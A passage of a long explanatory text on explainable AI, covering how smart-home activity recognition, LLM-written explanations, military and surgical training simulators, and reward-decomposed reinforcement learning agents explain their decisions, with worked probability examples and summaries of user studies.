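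These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. For uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, they apply from 2 December 2027. People also have a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but only when the decision relies on one of these listed uses, so a hospital's use of a high-risk medical device to read a scan does not by itself give the patient this right.

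## How do systems that recognise human activities explain their guesses?

Activity recognition means inferring what a person is doing from sensors or video. A smart home can use it to turn off the stove when the resident goes out, and a watch can use it to log a run. Unlike a patient waiting for a diagnosis, the person being observed usually knows the right answer. Someone washing the kitchen floor knows that they aren't cooking. But they rarely know what the sensors recorded or how the system turned that data into a label, so they can easily spot a mistake without knowing what caused it.

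### From sensor events to a label

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The system first combines the events that mark the start and end of a condition into a single state, such as a drawer being open from 10:18 to 10:19. It then divides the stream of states into short windows, and a classifier picks the most likely activity for each window from a fixed list. An explainable classifier also scores how much each event mattered to its choice and gives the highest-scoring events as the explanation.

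In one example, the window lasts 16 seconds, and a phone rings for the first 13. The resident starts near the medicines, spends eight seconds in the hall, moves their hands and goes back to the medicines. A person reading this record might conclude that the resident was taking a pill or answering the phone.

Activity recognition systems make some odd mistakes. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (Das, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) collects examples from earlier research. One system labelled 13% of work activities as relaxing, another labelled 6% of tooth-brushing as sleeping, and a third labelled 2% of sleeping as housekeeping. A smart home that acts on such labels may turn off the lights while the resident is still up.

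### Cooking or cleaning?

Suppose a system has to guess whether a resident is cooking or cleaning. The resident does both equally often, so the odds start out even. The system has learned from earlier recordings how often each sensor reading occurs during each activity.

| Reading | During cooking | During cleaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge opened | 60% | 20% | 3:1 |
| Motion in the kitchen | 80% | 40% | 2:1 |
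| Stove off | 20% | 80% | 1:4 |

One evening the system records all three readings. It multiplies their ratios, as EluciDebug did with words, and gets 3 × 2 × 1/4 = 1.5. Odds of 1.5 to 1 give cooking a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60, so the system labels the activity "cooking". The resident was actually cleaning and has questions about the label.

The system guessed cooking because the combined evidence from the fridge and the motion sensor favoured it by 6 to 1. This outweighed the evidence from the stove, which favoured cleaning by 4 to 1.

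The system guessed "cooking" rather than "cleaning" because of the fridge reading. Without it, the odds would have been 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, the probability of cooking 0.33, and the label "cleaning".

To work out what its guess would have been if the stove had been on, the system has to go back to the table, because the record of the evening has a ratio only for a stove that was off. The stove is on during 80% of cooking and 20% of cleaning, a ratio of 4:1, which would have raised the odds of cooking to 24:1 and the probability to 0.96.

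The resident now checks the fridge and finds a loose sensor that has been reporting an open door all day. Leaving the sensor out of the calculation gives the probability of 0.33 above. Recording the door as closed instead would change the result, because a closed door is also evidence. It occurs in 40% of cooking and 80% of cleaning, so the odds would drop to 0.25 and the probability to 0.20. The label is correct in both cases, but the 0.20 depends on a closed-door reading that the sensor never made.

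A loose sensor is only one possible reason for a wrong guess with the explanation "because the fridge was opened". Whoever labelled the training recordings may have marked some cleaning as cooking, which would make the 3:1 ratio wrong. Or the sensor and the labels may be fine and the resident unusual, for instance because they keep insulin in the fridge and open it several times a day. The explanation is the same and faithful in all three cases, but the first needs a new sensor, the second better labels and the third a setting for this resident. To tell the cases apart, someone has to check the sensor's history, the training recordings and the resident's habits, none of which the explanation contains.

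The method of calculation can also cause errors. The system multiplies the ratios as if the readings were independent, but nobody can open the fridge without moving about in the kitchen. If opening the fridge always sets off the motion sensor, the two readings together should count as 3:1, not 6:1. The odds then fall to 0.75 and the probability of cooking to 0.43, so the system would have chosen the right label even with the loose sensor. A list of contributing sensors does not show the resident this error.

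### Which questions are worth answering?

In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared explanations that answer different types of question in a controlled study with more than 200 participants. They showed people examples of a system's behaviour with automatically generated answers to why, why-not, how-to or what-if questions, then tested how well people understood the system. A how-to question asks what would produce a given result. Explanations of why the system had behaved as it did led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. People who were told why it had not done something else understood less, though they still performed adequately. Why-not answers may be harder to understand because they make the reader keep two outcomes in mind, as with the fridge above.

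A developer who wants to offer such answers has to work out how to extract them from the model. Lim and Dey's Intelligibility Toolkit (2010) provides ready-made methods for eight types of explanation and the four kinds of model that were then most common in such applications: rules, decision trees, naive Bayes and hidden Markov models, which treat the activity as a hidden state that changes over time and produces the sensor readings. The calculation depends on the model. For example, a why-not answer can compare ratios in naive Bayes, while in a decision tree it can compare the branch the system followed with one that leads to the other result. Lim and Dey tried the toolkit in three sample applications. Recognition systems have since moved to neural networks, which are not among the toolkit's four kinds of model.

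### Six weeks with the office door displays

In an experiment like the one from 2009, people study a system's behaviour briefly and then answer questions about it. For *How it Works* (2007), Tullio, Dey and colleagues followed eight office workers for six weeks as the workers used a prototype in their ordinary work. The prototype estimated whether the workers' managers could be interrupted.

The software was used with four managers in a university's human resources department. For three months, it prompted each manager once an hour to report how interruptible they were, and learned to predict the answers from keyboard and mouse activity, the windows on the screen, nearby wireless access points and sound. Its predictions matched 94% to 98% of the managers' own reports. A 12-inch screen beside each office door then displayed the current estimate as a colour, from red for "very uninterruptible"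 to green.

Half of the workers saw only the colour. The screens outside the other two managers' offices also listed up to three features that had contributed most to the estimate, such as "talking detected". The researchers interviewed the workers once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, about a week apart. They asked what the workers thought the system could sense and how they thought it reached an estimate.

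The list of features made no significant difference. Over the weeks, both groups got better at ruling out sensors the system did not have, but mainly by watching the display and thinking about what was feasible. On average, they named 2.1 correct sensors at the beginning and 2.0 at the end. People who learned about a new sensor from the screen had nearly always forgotten it by the next interview, unless it was the microphone.

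Their ideas about how the system worked hardly changed either. Two people thought it went through a list of yes-or-no rules. Two thought it recognised what the manager was doing and looked up the activity in a list of priorities, and three thought it compared current activity with a past average. The last idea was closest to the truth, and two of the three people who held it had never seen the features.

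The eighth participant believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When an interviewer asked why the display might be red while the manager was free, the participant suggested that she had finished her work but "hadn't hit the key". The participant saw the features but took them for the manager's own reasons for choosing the colour. The explanation was on the screen every day, and the participant fitted it into a mistaken mental model.

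Tullio and colleagues suspect that the feedback was at too low a level. The workers could see which inputs mattered, but not how the system combined them or what it had learned during the three months of training. The feedback was also incomplete, because the researchers displayed only the features that were both important and easy to interpret. For one manager, a model using only the readable features would have been right 86.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the full model.

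With four people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It is better evidence that mental models can be hard to change. It also showed that the system could not detect whether anyone was in the room, a fault that a list of features was unlikely to reveal. Workers sometimes found the office empty when the display marked the manager as interruptible. To understand why, they would have needed to know which sensor was missing.

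### Admitting to 60%

The door displays showed uncertainty as a yellow region in the middle of the colour scale. Designers have hoped that showing uncertainty would make people trust a system more. According to Tullio and colleagues, *Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence*, by Antifakos, Kern and colleagues, showed that displaying confidence levels could increase trust in a system that handled notifications.

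Lim and Dey later found that whether explanations help depends on how certain the system is. In a large controlled study, they varied the certainty of two applications, one that responded to the user's location and one that responded to sounds. Explanations improved people's impressions of an application when it was very certain, and harmed them when it behaved appropriately but displayed low certainty. In the kitchen example, a resident who was cooking would have been satisfied with the label "cooking" alone, but might think less of the system on learning that it had been only 60% sure.

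That is a disadvantage for the maker of the system, but not obviously for the resident. A guess with a 60% probability will be wrong four times in ten if the system's probabilities are accurate, and a resident who knows this has reason not to let the system control the stove.

### Sentences from sensor codes

Das and colleagues used recordings of one household from a public collection and applied three general-purpose explanation methods to a neural network: LIME; SHAP, a version of the Shapley values that Lundberg's team used for surgery; and Anchors, which looks for an if-then rule that accounts for a single result. Each method produces a list of sensors, such as "M026, M017, T002". A resident who asks why the system guessed they were asleep would not understand such a list, so the researchers wrote templates that turn it into a sentence.

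Explanations based on SHAP were accurate in 92% of cases, the highest rate, though the more accurate methods tended to differ in how much computing they needed. Everyday users preferred an explanation in words to a bare label in 84% of the scenarios, but no single method was the favourite in all of them.

Some kinds of explanation also made people more confident in the recognition system's accuracy and others made them less confident, even though the researchers had controlled for the truthfulness of the explanations at this stage. People's confidence therefore depended partly on the explanation method, which is a poor guide to whether the system is right.

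DeXAR, an experimental system that Luca Arrotta and colleagues published in 2022, converts each window of sensor data into an image so that it can use networks and heat maps designed for images. It then turns the highlighted areas into sentences. The most effective version in the user study used a network that learns prototypes, which are typical examples of each activity, and classifies a new window by its similarity to them. Explanations that refer to these prototypes can therefore be faithful to how the network classifies.

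### Language models as writers and judges

Both systems generate their sentences with fixed rules. Fiori and colleagues object that the sentences are stiff and that someone has to write more rules for every new device or activity. They tried two ways of using a language model instead.

In the first, called LLMe2e, the language model both recognises the activity and explains it. It receives a description of the home, the list of possible activities and the states in one window with their times. It is instructed to reason step by step, choose an activity and write a short explanation for non-experts that begins "I predicted the activity". LLMe2e needs no training data from the home because it relies on what the model has already learned about daily life. On two public datasets, it was slightly less accurate than a leading conventional method.

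The second, LLMExplainer, uses a conventional classifier to recognise the activity. The language model receives only the chosen activity and the states that the classifier's explanation method marked as important, and puts them into words. This design is safer if the explanation has to be faithful, since the language model does not pick the reasons. However, any mistake in the marked states carries over into the explanation. The language model also has little information for answering a resident who asks why the answer was not "cleaning", because it receives neither the score for cleaning nor the evidence for it.

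The instructions in both designs forbid inferences that the data do not directly support. This rule is easy to break. For the kitchen, a natural explanation would be "I predicted cooking mainly because the subject took food out of the fridge", but the sensor recorded only the door, and in the loose-sensor case it did not record even that.

In two surveys of more than 200 people in total, participants preferred the language models' explanations to the rule-based ones. Fiori and colleagues still name over-reliance as the main risk, and give examples in which the model wrote an intuitive explanation for a wrong prediction. Readers might have doubted those predictions if the explanation had been a clumsy list of sensors.

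Language models can also judge explanations. Fiori and colleagues cite work in which a model's ratings came very close to the results of a user survey. Replacing surveys with a model would make comparing methods much cheaper. But such surveys measure which explanations people appreciate, so a model that reproduces their results will presumably also give high ratings to fluent accounts of things that never happened.

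### First impressions of a video system

Video shows more than a door sensor does, and a user can watch the recording to check the system's label. Whether people check depends partly on what they see first. In a 2021 experiment by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, people used a tool that recognised activities in cooking videos to verify whether kitchen rules were followed. Each rule tested either a strength or a weakness of the tool. The researchers varied the order of the rules and gave explanations to only some participants.

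People who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more errors, because a good first impression led them to accept its wrong answers, though they also formed a more accurate picture of what it was good at. People who saw its weaknesses first relied more on their own judgement and made fewer errors, but underestimated the tool. Since the group with the better mental model of the system's abilities made worse decisions, designers should be cautious about treating an accurate mental model as evidence of good decisions. The result also suggests that a sales demonstration built from a system's best cases is a bad way to prepare people to catch its mistakes.

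### Who reads the explanation?

None of these systems became a household product. People used the door displays for six weeks in two buildings, while DeXAR and the systems built by Das's and Fiori's teams ran on recorded data. Products that recognise activities usually ask for confirmation instead of giving reasons. When an Apple Watch detects a workout, for example, it offers to record it, and the wearer can accept, choose a different type of workout or dismiss the message. Like a "not junk" button, the message lets people correct a wrong guess but doesn't show what led to it.

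Explaining a guess to the wearer of a device works because the wearer knows whether they are running. Das and colleagues instead considered a carer who remotely monitors an older person living alone. The carer cannot compare the label with what happened, so the explanation is most of the evidence they have. If the system reports cooking because the fridge was opened, the carer cannot see whether a sensor is loose. But they may still guess that the report is wrong if they know the person keeps insulin in the fridge.

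An explanation also gives the carer more information than the label does. In the 16-second example above, the explanation for "taking medicine" would include a phone call and the resident's movements between two parts of the home, timed to the second. The resident may have agreed to share the label without ever thinking about these details. An explanation that mentions how often the fridge opens could reveal a diabetic's injections to a relative who did not know about them.

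The office study had a small version of this problem. The screens hung in a corridor, so anyone who walked past could read "talking detected" and know that the manager was in conversation. Some managers had been unwilling to have even their photographs on display. One worker ruled out cameras because they would be "too Big Brother". The system had no cameras, but it used the computers to detect voices.

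The language model prompts that Fiori and colleagues designed contain the layout of the home, the household items being monitored and when the resident used them. If the model runs on another company's servers, the system sends that company all of this information for every time window that needs a label or an explanation, even if no one reads the result.

A designer could give the resident the full list of events and the carer a summary, such as "more time in the kitchen than usual". This protects the resident's privacy but makes it harder for the carer to notice a fault, because the summary looks much the same whether the resident opened the fridge or the sensor fell off.

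## How do characters in training simulators explain their actions?

A military exercise normally ends with an after-action review, a structured discussion of what to do better. Soldiers use it to "discover for themselves what happened during the training and why", according to a US Army field manual quoted by Lane, Core and colleagues in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*. After a live exercise, trainees can question everyone who took part. Instructors often play the enemy, and in the review they explain their plans and how they reacted to the trainees' moves. In a simulator, software controls the enemy and often the trainee's own troops. Trainees can watch a replay and look up casualty figures, but neither explains why a simulated soldier acted as it did.

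Without an explanation of why simulated soldiers acted as they did, trainees may not know whether their orders or the software caused a failure. Suppose a captain orders a platoon to clear a building, and the platoon stops in the street and takes casualties. The captain may have sent it across open ground without covering fire, or the software may have carried out a sensible order badly. The replay could look the same in both cases, but the captain should give a different order next time only in the first case. In the second, the developers need to fix the software. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, worried that trainees would feel that their orders made no difference, or would blame the software for failures that their orders had caused.

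Explanations also help the people who check whether simulated forces behave realistically. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a simulated rifleman who never checks the rules of engagement, which govern when a soldier may fire. Without explanations, an observer would have to watch simulations until the rifleman fired at a forbidden target. If the observer could ask about the reasoning behind a single shot, they might notice the missing check immediately.

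### Debrief: rerunning a pilot's decision

Debrief was one of the first systems to explain a simulated character's decisions. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, describes a typical mission in which the character, a fighter pilot on patrol, spots an unknown aircraft on the radar. An E2C surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot closes in and destroys it with a missile. After the mission, Debrief displays a summary, and the user selects the statement "I started using my weapons" and asks why.

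MYCIN would have replayed the rules it had used. The pilot program applies more than 6,000 rules in a typical run, and many of them deal with details of the programming. Debrief instead experiments on the decision:

1. It recalls the situation. During the mission, Debrief recorded each important decision along with everything that had changed since the previous one, so it can rebuild what the pilot knew at that moment.
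2. It reruns the decision on a copy of that situation, disconnected from the simulator, to check that the pilot program chooses the same action again.
3. It removes one fact at a time and reruns the decision. If the program now chooses a different action, the fact mattered. Debrief first finds that the enemy aircraft mattered, then tests individual facts about it. This takes seven reruns.
4. It reports the facts that mattered and an action that the pilot might have taken if the situation had been slightly different.

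In this case, the pilot used weapons partly because it had already chosen a path for the interception and the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Otherwise, it might have flown towards the aircraft to reduce the distance. The user can then ask why the rules allowed an attack. Debrief answers that the pilot knew the aircraft was hostile, had identified it electronically and had received confirmation from the E2C.

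The reruns use the pilot's own decision program, so if Debrief reports a fact, that fact affected the decision. But Debrief can miss facts. Johnson acknowledged that it might not detect that a decision depended on something being absent, unless the programmers had recorded the absence explicitly, for example with the value "unknown". Because Debrief removes facts one at a time, it can also miss two facts that are each sufficient. Suppose the pilot may attack if either its own sensors or the E2C has identified the aircraft as hostile, and both have. Removing either fact leaves the decision unchanged, so neither appears to matter.

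Johnson tried the Debrief prototype with US Naval Reserve fighter pilots and reported, without giving figures, that they found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. They often wanted to question statements within the explanations, so he added questions about the simulated pilot's beliefs. Debrief relied on Soar, the software architecture in which the simulated pilot was built, and could not simply be attached to other simulators.

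### Full Spectrum Command: from an order to a soldier's movements

The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California and the game company Quicksilver Software built the training simulator Full Spectrum Command for the US Army. According to Core and colleagues, van Lent's team coined the term "explainable artificial intelligence" to describe the simulator's explanation system. The trainee plays a captain in charge of about 120 soldiers, who fight insurgents in a virtual copy of an urban training site at Fort Benning, Georgia. Before the mission, the trainee fills in a grid that gives each platoon a task for each phase. During the mission, the trainee sees only what a captain on the ground would see, and can change the plan by radio.

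The software turns each platoon's task into movements by dividing both the task and the platoon. If the task is to clear a building, the division looks like this:

- Clear the building (platoon)
  - Secure the perimeter (one squad)
  - Assault the building (the remaining squads)
    - Clear a floor (usually one squad at a time)
      - Clear a room (a fire team of four soldiers)
        - Move to assigned positions in the room (individual soldiers)

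Each task has conditions for starting it, finishing it and abandoning it (heavy casualties, for example). A separate part of the software handles immediate reactions, such as taking cover or returning fire. A soldier crouching behind a wall may therefore be carrying out part of the captain's order or just reacting to a shot.

While the mission runs, the program logs every shot, every new unit and task, and every change to a unit or task. A mission lasts from 30 minutes to two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of records. At the start of the review, the explanation system searches these records for nine kinds of key event and marks them on a timeline. Six are the killing or wounding of a friendly soldier, an enemy soldier or a civilian. The other three are a friendly unit's first contact with the enemy, the start of a platoon's task and the completion of that task. Closely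 spaced marks often indicate an important moment, and the trainee can jump to it in the replay.

The trainee can also click on any friendly soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon. The program answers by filling in sentence templates with details from the log.

| Question | Example of the information in the answer |
|---|---|
| What is the platoon's mission? | Clear the building: secure the perimeter and assault the building |
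| What is the platoon's mission status? | The mission is active; 1st squad is securing the perimeter and 2nd squad is waiting to assault |
| How is the platoon task organized? | Three squads, with 9, 9 and 7 soldiers |
| How many soldiers are in the platoon? | 25, of whom 2 are dead and 1 is wounded |
| What is the platoon's ammo status? | No heavy ammunition left; more than 75% of the light ammunition used |

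These are not why questions, but the answers can still help to show whether a problem lies in an order or in how it was carried out. A captain who wonders why nobody has entered the building can see that one squad is waiting while another secures the perimeter. If the platoon's mission is not the one the captain meant to assign, the mistake may be in the plan. But the answers do not explain why the squad at the perimeter is taking so long, or why a soldier ran across the street.

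### Missing answers and removed answers

The system could not answer the question "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" The task hierarchy contained the order of the two steps but no reason for it, much as MYCIN's tetracycline rule did not mention stained teeth. van Lent and colleagues thought writing a reason into every task would be unwieldy. Instead, they proposed an approach similar to XPLAIN's, in which a planning program would derive the tasks from the basic principles of the subject.

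Early versions could also answer questions about squads and fire teams. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep trainees' attention on the platoons, which a captain commands directly, and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Experts had disagreed about how to interpret the doctrine, and the developers had limited time. Van Lent and colleagues say someone who only watched the soldiers would not notice the differences.

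The explanations therefore exposed faults that the replay did not. Hiding the explanations from trainees may have been reasonable, since a new captain could have learned the wrong procedure from a squad's answer. But it also made it harder for instructors to tell whether a mission had failed because a squad carried out a good order incorrectly. The developers could have kept the detailed answers for instructors and testers.

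Full Spectrum Command was in regular use as a training aid, unlike most systems in this field. Instructors used early versions in the captains' course at Fort Benning from the summer of 2002 and the final version from February 2003. By 2004, about 20% of the course's instructors were using it. US soldiers also used it in Afghanistan to train captains in the new Afghan National Army.

The Army Research Institute evaluated the training aid in 2003. Of the soldiers who had used it, 60% said it had high training value and 18% said it had little or none. This is good evidence that soldiers valued the simulator. It doesn't show whether they learned anything from the five questions, because the evaluation was not designed to test the explanations and reported no results about them.

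### What explanations need from a simulator

The same institute then tried to build an explanation system that could work with several simulators. In *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues connected a prototype to Full Spectrum Command and to OneSAF, another Army simulator, and found that neither recorded enough information to explain characters' actions. In OneSAF, a fire team throws a grenade into a room before entering to suppress enemy fire. The simulator stored the throw as a step in a procedure but not its purpose, so the soldier could not answer "Why did you throw a grenade into the room?"

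The logs had other problems. Full Spectrum Command recorded events but not regular positions, so the system usually could not determine where a soldier was between events. Some records were too detailed to be useful. In one case, the log showed the software creating a task and updating it four times within 0.002 seconds. The software was only filling in details, but an explanation that reported each update would have made the soldier seem to change his mind repeatedly.

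A system can also give contradictory answers from records that each look accurate. In a dialogue that Lane and colleagues published, an enemy soldier called Gligoric reports that he is withdrawing. Asked about his health at the same moment, he replies that he has been killed in action. The two answers presumably came from separate records, one of tasks and one of injuries.

Core and colleagues' system keeps the explanation software separate from the simulator. It copies the simulator's behaviours and logs into a database. When a user picks a question from a menu, one module retrieves the relevant facts and another turns them into English. Most of this can be reused with a new simulator, but somebody has to specify the new questions and find a way to import the behaviours. How much work that takes depends on how the simulator stores them:

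- If it stores goals and the conditions and effects of each action, the system can import them automatically.
- If it uses rules, a developer has to mark what each part is for. Having ammunition is a condition for firing, for example, while a friendly soldier in the line of fire is a reason to stop. Other parts of a rule may only do internal bookkeeping.
- If the behaviour is ordinary program code, somebody has to write a separate description of it, including the goals.

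The last method works with any simulator but, as with MYCIN's explanation routines, somebody has to update the description whenever the code changes.

### Can explanations expose a pilot's hidden mistakes?

VISTA, a toolkit from the company Soar Technology, also kept the explanations separate. *Explaining Agent Behavior* (Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, 2006) describes a second program that observes a simulated pilot and reconstructs reasons for its actions. It combines the record of the pilot's behaviour with descriptions of the pilot's design and of air combat. A user can click on one of the pilot's goals to see what it is for, which conditions led the pilot to pursue it, and why the pilot is not pursuing something else. Keeping the programs separate makes the toolkit more widely usable and avoids slowing the pilot down, but the explanations are less direct than Debrief's because the second program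 has no access to the pilot's actual reasoning.

Taylor and colleagues tested a VISTA prototype with six software testers and six engineers experienced in programming such characters. The participants studied a description of a correct interception and then looked for mistakes in three recordings. The pilot did everything correctly in one recording, chose the wrong missile in another, and began the interception too early in the third. Half of the participants had the explanations, while the others had a basic display of details such as altitude, speed and weapons.

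Both groups did well when a mistake was visible in the aircraft's movements. The group with explanations described the pilot's reasoning better and detected errors more consistently. The explanations helped most when the pilot did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reason, because such errors were hard or impossible to see from outside.

Taylor and colleagues reported these results without figures, and each group had only three people of each type. The fuller display also included information the basic one lacked, such as the enemy's distance and direction, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. The participants were checking software, not learning to fly, so we can't tell from the study whether the explanations would help a trainee.

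### Beliefs and goals

A trainee with no interest in software may prefer the kind of answer a colleague would give. Suppose a trainee commanding a simulated fire crew orders a firefighter into a house, but the firefighter stays outside. The trainee needs to know why in order to learn the right lesson, which is to speak more clearly if the firefighter did not understand the order, or to give a safer order if the firefighter believed the stairs were about to collapse.

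In the Netherlands, Maaike Harbers and her colleagues designed characters to give such answers. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, discusses how to build virtual players whose behaviour people can understand through the reasons behind it. Each character is a BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent, which has a set of goals and chooses actions that serve them, depending on what it believes about the situation. An explanation can give a belief ("I thought the stairs were unsafe"), a goal ("I wanted to avoid being injured") or both. The explanation can be faithful because the character uses the same beliefs and goals to choose its actions. As with XPLAIN, developers have to build the character this way from the start, whereas Core and colleagues tried to add explanations to existing simulators.

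A character may have many beliefs and several levels of goals, so the designer has to decide which ones its explanations should mention. *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* reports a study in which 20 trainees compared explanations produced by four selection methods and chose the ones they considered most useful. Their choices can help a designer keep explanations relevant, but trainees may not be good judges of which explanations will improve their next performance.

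Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) later studied people working in teams with software agents. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, they found that explanations improved the users' experience but did not always improve the team's performance.

### Opponents that record their reasons

Air forces now want simulated opponents that adapt to what the trainee does. Developers can train these opponents by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error, but people may find the resulting decisions hard to interpret. *Computer-Generated Forces Team Behavior within Air Combat Simulations* (Reinisch, Ruther and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for enemy aircraft that records the reasons for each decision, for use in the debriefing.

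The design works at three levels: the team, groups within it and single aircraft. At each level, the software estimates what the trainees are trying to do, then calculates the risks and opportunities of its own side's current tactic. It changes the tactic if the risk exceeds a set limit or if it finds no opportunity to complete the task. If no manoeuvre by a single aircraft would work, its group needs a new tactic, and if no group tactic would work, the team needs one. When the enemy breaks off an attack, an instructor could look up which limit the risk had exceeded and at which level.

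Such a record could also explain moves that look foolish in the replay. The enemy software acts only on what its own sensors detect, so it may fly towards a trainee's aircraft that its radar has missed. An instructor who saw only the complete picture could mistake this for bad tactics.

Reinisch and colleagues had built a demonstrator in which the simulated aircraft could fight pilots, but they had not yet held their planned trials with experts. The record would also have the same gap as Full Spectrum Command's task hierarchy, because it could show the trainee that the risk had exceeded the limit but not why the limit was set there.

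### Explaining the trainee's mistake

A correct account of a character's action may still leave trainees unsure what they did wrong. Lane and colleagues give the example of a unit that stops because it is under fire. The soldiers can explain the delay, but the trainee's mistake may have been failing to provide cover earlier. Lane and colleagues proposed an automated tutor that would let the trainee discover the reason for the delay, then ask what was missing from the plan. If the trainee had no ideas, the tutor would hint at nearby units that could have provided covering fire.

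Core and colleagues built a prototype of such a tutor for a negotiation exercise. The trainee plays a US Army captain who has to persuade a doctor to move a clinic away from the site of a planned attack without revealing the plan. The virtual doctor's trust depends on how familiar the captain is, whether the captain seems truthful and whether the two share goals. In the sample conversation, the captain says that the Army cannot protect the clinic. The doctor asks whether the Army is going to attack, the captain says yes, and the doctor refuses to move.

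Afterwards, the tutor asks the trainee to pick a line that could have gone better and to question the doctor about it. The trainee picks the "yes" and learns that the doctor no longer trusts the captain and that their sense of shared goals has weakened, because the captain is committed to something the doctor does not want. The doctor's answers explain this reaction, but the tutor has to connect it to the trainee's mistake of admitting to the attack and point out that the captain could have been honest without giving details of the plan.

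The trainee had also missed an earlier chance to build trust with a remark such as "nice to meet you". Such an omission is hard for trainees to find by questioning characters, because there is no event to ask about. Core, Traum and colleagues therefore treat questioning the doctor as discovery that needs guidance (*Teaching Negotiation Skills through Practice and Reflection with Virtual Humans*, 2006). In the prototype, however, people marked the teaching points in the log by hand, and the developers had planned but not yet run an evaluation with users.

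A tutor may also need to know why the trainee made the mistake. Mioch, Harbers and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Human Understanding through Intelligent Explanations* that individual explanations require some understanding of the user's beliefs as well as their observable behaviour. For example, a tutor can't tell from a log of soldiers' movements whether the captain who sent them across an open street didn't know that they needed cover, or knew it but believed that the street was empty. The captain needs a lesson in tactics in the first case and needs to scout more carefully in the second.

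Surgical simulators focus on the trainee's mistakes, and researchers have tested their feedback in randomised trials. The Virtual Operative Assistant, which Mirchi and colleagues at McGill University published in 2020, assesses simulated brain tumour operations. It compares the trainee with skilled surgeons on a few measures, such as bleeding and the force applied with an instrument, and shows which ones need to improve. In a 2022 trial by Fazlollahi and colleagues with 70 medical students, those who received this feedback scored higher than those taught remotely by an expert and those who received no feedback. Another AI system from the same laboratory calculated the scores. No group received only an overall verdict, so the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the reasons and how much from being assessed at all.

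A follow-up analysis in 2023 found that students trained with the assistant had become safer but also slower and less efficient at removing the tumour. The feedback had measured safety but not speed or efficiency. In a 2025 trial with 87 medical students, Giglio and colleagues tested a newer tutor from the laboratory that gives feedback during the operation. Students performed better when a human instructor used the AI's assessment to give them personal advice than when they received the AI's feedback alone.

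## How can the actions of a learned agent be explained?

The soldiers in Full Spectrum Command carried out tasks that programmers had written, so the explanation system could look up a platoon's task and report it. Debrief could rerun a simulated pilot's rules. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, has no such tasks or rules. Developers write a scoring function and let the agent play thousands of games, and training adjusts the numbers in a neural network to raise the scores. If the agent learns to surround a building before entering it, no part of the network is labelled "secure the perimeter".

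### What the agent calculates

The network does calculate something that an interface can display. Describing it takes a few terms:

- A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position and health of every unit in a battle game.
- An action is a move the agent can make in that state, such as attacking or retreating.
- A reward is the number of points, positive or negative, that the agent receives after an action.
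- A policy is the rule, here a learned one, by which the agent chooses an action in each state.
- The expected return of an action is the average total of future rewards if the agent takes that action now and then follows its policy.

Researchers write the expected return of action *a* in state *s* as

Q(s, a) = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The *r*s are the rewards in the order they arrive, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives third counts as 8.1. Many agents estimate Q for every available action and take the one with the highest value.

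Suppose an agent estimates the value of attacking at 3 and the value of retreating at 1. "It attacked because 3 is more than 1" is a faithful explanation, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the attack made sense.

### Splitting the expected return by kind of reward

The total reward is often a sum of different kinds of points, which the developers add together before the agent sees them. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping the kinds separate, so that the agent learns one estimate for each and chooses by their sum. In the example, the estimates might look like this:

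| | Damage to the enemy | Own losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 12 | −9 | 3 |
| Retreat | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Attack minus retreat | +10 | −8 | +2 |

The agent chooses to attack because attacking scores 10 points better on damage and only 8 points worse on losses. A commander who reads the bottom row can see that the agent attacks despite predicting heavy losses, which the totals of 3 and 1 did not show.

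The commander may think that losses should count double. Attacking would then score 12 − 18 = −6 and retreating 2 − 2 = 0, so the agent would retreat. The choice reverses once losses count more than 1.25 times as much as they do now, so this was a close decision.

This calculation reuses estimates from an agent that learned under the old weights, and each estimate assumes that the agent will follow its present policy after the first move. If the developers doubled the penalty and retrained the agent, it might learn to attack briefly and pull back. Its estimates for attacking might then be 8 points for damage and −3 for losses before doubling, for a total score of 8 − 6 = 2. If the estimates for retreating had not changed, the agent would still attack.

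With ten kinds of reward, the full list of differences is hard to read. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues shorten it to a "minimal sufficient explanation". This contains the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, and the main disadvantages that show why each of those advantages is needed. Suppose attacking is better by 10 for damage, 4 for territory and 1 for scouting, and worse by 11 for losses and 1 for fuel. The disadvantages add up to 12. Damage and territory together make 14, so the display can leave out scouting. It can also leave out fuel, because the 11 for losses is enough to outweigh the 10 for damage and show that territory is needed.

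### When the bars are wrong

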